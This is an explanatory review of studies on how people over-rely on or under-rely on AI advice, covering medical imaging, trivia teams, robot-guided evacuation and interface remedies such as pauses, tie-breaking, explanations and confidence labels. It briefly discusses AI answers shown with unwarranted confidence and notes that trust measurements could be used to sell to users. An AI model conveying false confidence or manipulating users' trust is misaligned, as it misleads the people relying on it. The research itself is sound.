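| Physician's judgement of the sources | Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | How often CORA was right in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) | 84% |
| None supported it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) | 67% |

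(The last column covers only cases in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both.)

Citations were a useful clue, since CORA was right more often when a source seemed to support its answer. But its errors were also much more convincing when they seemed to have support. Physicians who saw no support resisted nearly all of CORA's wrong answers, but also rejected two thirds of its right ones. The 65% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could be quite different. The citations also may not have changed anyone's mind. The researchers told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

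### Does experience help?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
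|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and just as accurate as the others when it was right. Experience therefore seems to have improved their judgement of the advice rather than simply making them more reluctant to accept it. They still misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

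The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so some of those mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time.

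*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a more direct comparison, in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 residents, which also found that more advanced training strongly reduced automation bias in breast imaging. Both samples are small, but experience helped in both.

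Experience may help less when the AI overlooks something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the tool.

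However, on 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, so they weren't simply copying it. The tool may have made them less willing to raise an alarm in general. In one normal case, the tool's marks carried suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that case without the tool, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

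Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain why they missed so many more. They may have looked at the right places but judged them less suspicious without a mark. An expert can examine a false mark and see that nothing is there, but when a mark is missing, the expert has to find the problem unaided while believing that a usually reliable tool has found nothing.

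### Skill at the task and skill with AI

Being good at a task and being good at using advice about it are different abilities. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and chose a final answer.

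The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of their two AI answers. Unlike most groups in earlier experiments, these players and their AI systems did better together than either did alone.

Gor and colleagues report over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%, but both rates would be higher under the definitions used for the dermatologists. The 1.7% is the share of initially right answers that teams gave up for an AI's wrong one, measured against all initially right answers, including those the AI teammates agreed with. The 3.9% appears to be a share of all questions, but the team was wrong at first and at least one AI was right in only about 38% of them. The teams therefore missed roughly one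 in ten of these chances to correct themselves.

Teams that were better at answering questions were not consistently better at using the AI. One of the strongest teams rejected too much right advice, while one of the weakest accepted too much wrong advice. Teams of middling ability struck the best balance. With only nine teams, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with knowledge mostly making people more reluctant to take advice. The strongest players also needed the advice less, so some of their reluctance was justified.

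The same problem appeared on questions where AI teammates could answer before the humans. Teams could silence an AI they thought would lose them points, and eight of the nine teams gained from doing so. The ninth, a strong team, silenced its AI teammates too readily and missed points the AIs would have won.

Teams were especially stubborn when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Players also favoured explanations with quotations, although an explanation that showed an understanding of the question was a better sign of a right answer. The dermatologists may have made a similar mistake when a citation persuaded them to accept a wrong answer.

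The teams did improve with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed, their rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Unlike the doctors in the trials, the players could see after each question whether an AI had been right, so some of their success may be due to feedback rather than expertise.

Knowledge of how AI works is another kind of expertise. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested 175 adults on mathematics, logic and machine learning. They then asked the participants to tell similar animals apart and to say which of two photographs showed more people. On some questions, participants saw a recommendation from a real image-recognition model.

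| Task | Correct with no recommendation | Change with a right recommendation | Change with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals | 58.7% | +31.3 points | −36.1 points |
| Comparing crowds | 71.9% | +18.1 points | −36.0 points |

Wrong recommendations therefore led people to miss about half of the crowd questions they would have got right alone, and an even larger share of the animal questions, so being able to do a task most of the time did not protect them much.

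The researchers deliberately made half of the recommendations wrong, though the models were right between 72% and 93% of the time in broader tests. If the effects in the table stayed the same and a model were right 80% of the time, its recommendations would raise accuracy by about 18 points on animals and 7 on crowds. People who followed them readily would make some avoidable mistakes but still be more accurate overall than they would be without them.

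The 19 people who scored highly on both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups. They were no better at the tasks themselves, so their advantage must have come from how they handled the advice. Part of that advantage may have come from using warning signs. For some animal questions, participants could watch a video showing that the model considered both answers almost equally likely. After watching it, people with stronger mathematics tended to reject more of these doubtful recommendations, while people with weaker mathematics tended to accept more. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

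People judged their own expertise poorly. More of those with low machine-learning scores called themselves experts than did those with medium or high scores. People who are overconfident in this way may be the least likely to notice that they can't judge the advice.

### Following a robot in an emergency

Physical danger should give people the strongest reason to be careful, but it also leaves them little time to think. Checking advice therefore becomes harder as mistakes become more harmful.

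In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot guided volunteers to a conference room, sometimes badly. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. According to Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the robot pointed people towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by. Every volunteer followed it, regardless of how well it had guided them earlier. CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. During the evacuation, some began to question the robot when it made obvious errors, but others still obeyed.

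Researchers at the University of California, Merced, study such situations in virtual reality, using a system that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built and describe in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. According to UC Merced, participants in the simulated fires experience heat, smoke and the smell of burning. In one study, more than half delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

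*Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (Turlock Journal, 2026) reports that nearly three in five participants in a virtual-reality study followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit mistakes. 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that 59% passed an emergency exit on the robot's guidance.

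Whether these people were foolish depends on what they could infer from the robot's behavior. A robot that passes an exit may be lost, or it may be avoiding a blocked exit. Suppose 5% of exits are blocked in a fire, and a robot leads people past a blocked exit 90% of the time. If it passes a usable exit only 1% of the time, an exit it passes has an 83% chance of being blocked, so people should follow the robot. If it often gets lost and passes 20% of usable exits, the chance falls to 19%. In that case, people who have seen the robot get lost should try the exit, especially if they can turn back.

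The robot's earlier mistakes were therefore relevant evidence, and most participants seem to have given them too little weight. But some may have thought that a robot bad at finding rooms would still have live information about a fire, or that a robot that admits its mistakes would be likely to notice the next one. Some people might also have missed the exit without any robot, so its guidance may not explain all of the 59%.

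Such excuses apply less to an earlier experiment from the same university. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify targets in a simulation as enemies or civilians, with advice from a robot. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. The robot's advice was in fact random.

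When a random adviser disagrees with someone whose first judgement is right 70% of the time, the adviser has only a 30% chance of being right. Participants didn't know the advice was random, and people who felt they were guessing had little to lose by switching. But those who had seen the target fairly clearly had good reason to keep their own answer.

The participants in these simulations knew they could not be burned or kill anyone. Some may have followed a robot out of curiosity, or because they assumed the researchers wanted them to. The Georgia volunteers' obedience is harder to dismiss because they were in a real building, with artificial smoke in the hallway and a smoke alarm going off. But they may have trusted the researchers not to put them in danger.

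## Which measures reduce acceptance of wrong advice and keep the good?

It is easy to make people accept less wrong advice from an AI. Someone who distrusts it enough will accept none, but will also lose all of its right advice. A measure against over-reliance succeeds only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. On a question with two possible answers, exactly one side of any disagreement is right, so

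gain in correct answers = wrong advice newly rejected − right advice newly rejected

A measure's net effect depends on how many cases of right and wrong advice people reject, not on the percentages alone. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements and wrong in 20. If people accept one percentage point less of the right advice, they lose 0.8 correct answers. To make up for that, they must reject four more percentage points of the wrong advice.

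Making people more suspicious of all advice reduces their acceptance of right advice as well as wrong. The imaginary person in the first worked example accepted 60 of 80 right pieces of advice and 12 of 20 wrong ones. Suppose a warning makes this person more reluctant to accept advice but no better at judging it, so that c rises from −0.46 to 0 while d′ stays at 0.42. They then accept about 47 of the right pieces and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 60% to 42%, but the person loses about 13 right answers to avoid about 4 wrong ones. Such a warning would make sense only if following wrong advice did far more harm than missing right advice, as with the leftover rice.

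### Answering first and enforced pauses

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), was an early test of whether such "cognitive forcing" also works with AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

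Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the same material. These three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
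| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, though people still did worse than those without AI when the AI was wrong. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy on these from about 72% to 67%, causing nearly as many mistakes as it prevented. When a correct answer also had to include the best replacement, overall accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

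People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They reported slightly less trust in these designs and slightly less desire to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. Across designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient.

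Later results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when they came first, and much less once people had formed an opinion from the reviews. This offers some support for looking at the evidence before the advice, but a product has no correct rating, so it doesn't show that people judged the summaries more accurately.

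A pause may help more after the AI's advice than before it, perhaps because it gives people time to consider the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice whenever they had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. With this pause, people accepted wrong advice less often and made better decisions overall. When trust was low, people instead saw a message for 10 seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. This didn't help, although people sometimes rate slow answers as more thoughtful.

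### Combining judgements without showing the advice

If people are bad at judging advice, one solution is not to show it to them. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The man with the rice could do something similar by settling on his own answer, asking the chatbot, and then asking his sister without telling her either answer.

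The researchers tested the idea on the ten datasets they had used to measure acceptance of AI advice. They combined the AI's answers with every possible pair of recorded judgements by people who had worked without AI, rather than testing new teams. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

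The gain did not come from filtering out wrong AI answers. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the outcomes were as follows:

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer matches the AI's when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| c | +0.63 | −0.31 |

The tie-breakers were hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones than people who saw the advice. They sided with the AI much more often, whether it was right or wrong, although they did not know its answer. This helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When it was wrong, final accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice and 17 points lower than for people alone. Independent combination is therefore mainly a remedy for under-reliance, since it accepts more wrong AI answers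 but gains even more right ones.

It also depends on the people being reasonably good at the task. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability q, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second agrees, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.8, accuracy is about 83%, better than either the people or the AI alone. If q rises to 0.9, accuracy is 87%, and following the AI alone would be better. But a hospital may not be free to do that. Berger and colleagues note that law and ethics often require a person to take responsibility for the decision.

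The method also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and about as well in two. The three failures all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own.

The main drawback is that a second person has to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of the improvement may come from this extra judgement rather than from hiding the AI's answer. But an organisation could save its best people for breaking ties. When the first person was a weak performer, a strong tie-breaker made the final decisions 17 points more accurate than AI advice did.

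### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can help people judge advice if checking it is easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. Otherwise, people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found very different results on two kinds of puzzle. In one experiment, people had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In another, they answered verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI got six out of ten right, and assigned 20 people to each kind of support.

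| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, AI-written explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Shapes, probability of each option | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic, nothing else | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Logic, AI-written explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
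| Logic, probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |

On the logic questions, AI-written explanations clearly helped people use more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, so people did better than the AI alone. On the shape puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could be due to chance. The results may differ because readers can notice a gap in a verbal argument, but have to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the groups were small and the AI models also differed.

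In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer to a shape puzzle and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the answer, while confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving accuracy, which was 49%.

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that people have learned to judge advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of decisions in which people correctly followed or overrode the AI rose from 61.8% with basic advice to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. But people had become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at spotting its errors. Across the whole experiment, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those cases. Accepting more advice therefore improved their decisions, but the same explanations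 could have done harm with a less accurate AI.

### Confidence labels and general warnings

A confidence label is quicker to read than an explanation, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that", which suggests that even an accurate label would lead that user to check less.

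The researchers then showed 5,151 Americans a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

People rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.62. They also rated answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. Showing high rather than low confidence raised ratings as much as being right did, even though the confidence shown was unrelated to whether an answer was right. There was no detectable difference in this effect between right and wrong answers, or between confidence shown as a label, a percentage or cautious wording.

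If the signs had always matched the truth, the two effects would have added up, and the gap between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15, which is still small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator they had seen made no detectable difference to their trust.

General warnings do even worse. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested the sort of warning that chatbot makers often print beside the text box. The 131 participants, at Paderborn University and online, sorted either abstract shapes or real and fake photographs, first alone and later with advice from a supposed AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Everyone knew the AI could make errors, but one group also read a warning to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on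 it.

The cautious group accepted 77% of the advice and the other group 78%. Wrong advice did about the same damage in both groups. Right advice raised the cautious group's ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart by 1.4 on the d′ scale, compared with 1.5 in the other group. So the warning slightly reduced the gain from right advice and had no clear benefit.

This supports the objection that users ignore warnings, at least when every answer carries the same one. "This AI can make mistakes" is true of both the advice to throw out the rice and the advice to eat it, so it can't help the man choose between them. The best response is to give people information about the particular case or change what they do before they decide. Some evidence supports each approach, but neither works reliably.

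### Published accuracy

People can also avoid wrong advice by choosing a better adviser. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer and learned the result every time.

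Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from earlier tests. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores because they did well in tests and badly in use.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chose a bad system, no score | Chose a bad system, with score | Expected when picking any high-scoring system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, with score |
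|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

(The first two columns of percentages count only decisions that people handed to an AI.)

When good systems are reasonably common, the score reduces acceptance of wrong advice and keeps the good. People handed over about as many decisions as before but chose better systems. Erlei and colleagues think people used the score poorly when bad systems were common, but the fourth column suggests people were less to blame. With nine bad systems, three of the four with high scores were bad, so even someone who always picked a high-scoring system would have picked a bad one three times in four.

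Participants' main mistake in that market was using the AI at all. Even a randomly chosen high-scoring system would have been right only about 34% of the time, while earlier studies suggested that people get 50–60% of such questions right alone. Participants still let the AI make about a third of their decisions. The score helped them choose between systems but not decide whether any was good enough to use.

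Another group faced the same nine bad systems but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They still handed over only 58% of their decisions. They lost about 147 coins each by keeping the rest, equal to roughly five correct answers out of 30. They had no reason to doubt the figures, so better disclosure alone wouldn't have fixed this. Real chatbots also differ much less in accuracy than these systems did. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions is far worse than a coin toss, and should be easier to avoid than one that is right 80% of the time when another is right 90% of the time.

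### Help that depends on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the AI's behaviour to the user's current level of trust. If a participant's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its next answer. If the rating was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Otherwise, the AI showed only its answer and its confidence.

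When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. The counter-arguments also reduced the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so people weren't simply rejecting all advice more often, whether good or bad.

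These experiments used a simulated AI, but the researchers repeated the test on 30 people per group with Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta.

| | Ordinary help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Explanations and counter-arguments were less useful when they came with every answer. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis. When the AI was overconfident, constant counter-arguments left highly trusting users worse off than having none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading counter-arguments closely when they see them every time, and occasional ones may get more attention.

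This is the most promising evidence for any measure in the interface, but it comes from groups of only 20 or 30 people who learned the right answer after every problem. That feedback alone makes people's trust more accurate, and chatbot users often don't get it. They also don't rate their trust after every answer. The researchers tried to infer trust from what had happened in earlier problems, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's actual ratings. The researchers acknowledge that a company that could measure trust well might also use those measurements to sell things.

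### When the adviser expresses doubt

Another measure is to show how certain a chatbot's answer is. Expressions of doubt lower people's confidence in an answer, but Warren and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people's reactions depended heavily on the wording. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

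Hedging can therefore lead people to reject good advice, and how much it does so depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose a chatbot disagrees with its users on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Users accept 70% of its plain answers and 40% of its hedged ones. If it hedges every answer, they accept 24 fewer right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones. If it hedges 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones, they accept 3 fewer right answers and 4.5 fewer wrong ones, which is a small net improvement.

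In this example, a hedge helps only if the hedged answer is more likely to be wrong than right. An honest "I'm 70% sure" could do harm if it made people fall back on their own worse guess, but it is more useful if it leads them to look the answer up. In Steyvers's study, wording that matched the model's real confidence helped readers spot doubtful answers but didn't help them find better ones.

Sources let people check an AI's answers. In another study by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues describe, people who checked them were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. But many people don't open the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer, and the dermatologists who used CORA had a similar problem. Some of the people Warren and colleagues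 interviewed wanted the chatbot to show the exact passage behind each claim, which would make checking quicker. This fits the finding that explanations help when checking is easy.

The chatbot could also decline to advise. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an adviser that stays silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth the user's time. In a simplified version for yes-or-no questions, let r be the chance that the advice is right when it contradicts the user, a the chance that the user accepts it, and k the cost of thinking it over, measured in correct decisions. Then

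value of giving the advice = a(2r − 1) − k

If r is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the advice adds 0.1 correct decisions on average. It isn't worth giving if considering it takes effort equivalent to 0.15 correct decisions. If r is 0.9, the advice adds 0.4 and is well worth that effort. In simulations, the adviser added more value than the usual kind and mostly avoided making experts' decisions worse. But it requires information about how good each user is and how they react to advice, and the researchers did not test it with people making live decisions.

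Developers' own guidelines recognise part of this trade-off. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranked responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution said that its Claude models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and that reliance on Claude was acceptable only if users would endorse it on reflection. A 2025 revision of the Model Spec discouraged language that could encourage emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from believing something false. These guidelines are statements of intent, and they benefit users only if a model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

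### What developers have reason to do

Developers may not want to add pauses or doubts if customers prefer an easy, confident assistant. Users found the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested more complex, and their overall accuracy did not improve, so a company would have had little reason to adopt these designs.

Overconfidence may eventually make users trust a company less. When Warren and colleagues told people that an answer was wrong, average trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and a sign of high confidence made the drop larger. But these people learned the truth at once, so a company whose users rarely discover its errors risks losing much less trust.

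Another measure is to require developers to publish how accurate their systems are. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants. They also warn that AI companies can choose flattering tests and leave out bad results. Their experiment shows that buyers can benefit even from an imperfect score, but it doesn't test how sellers would respond, because the systems and their prices were fixed.
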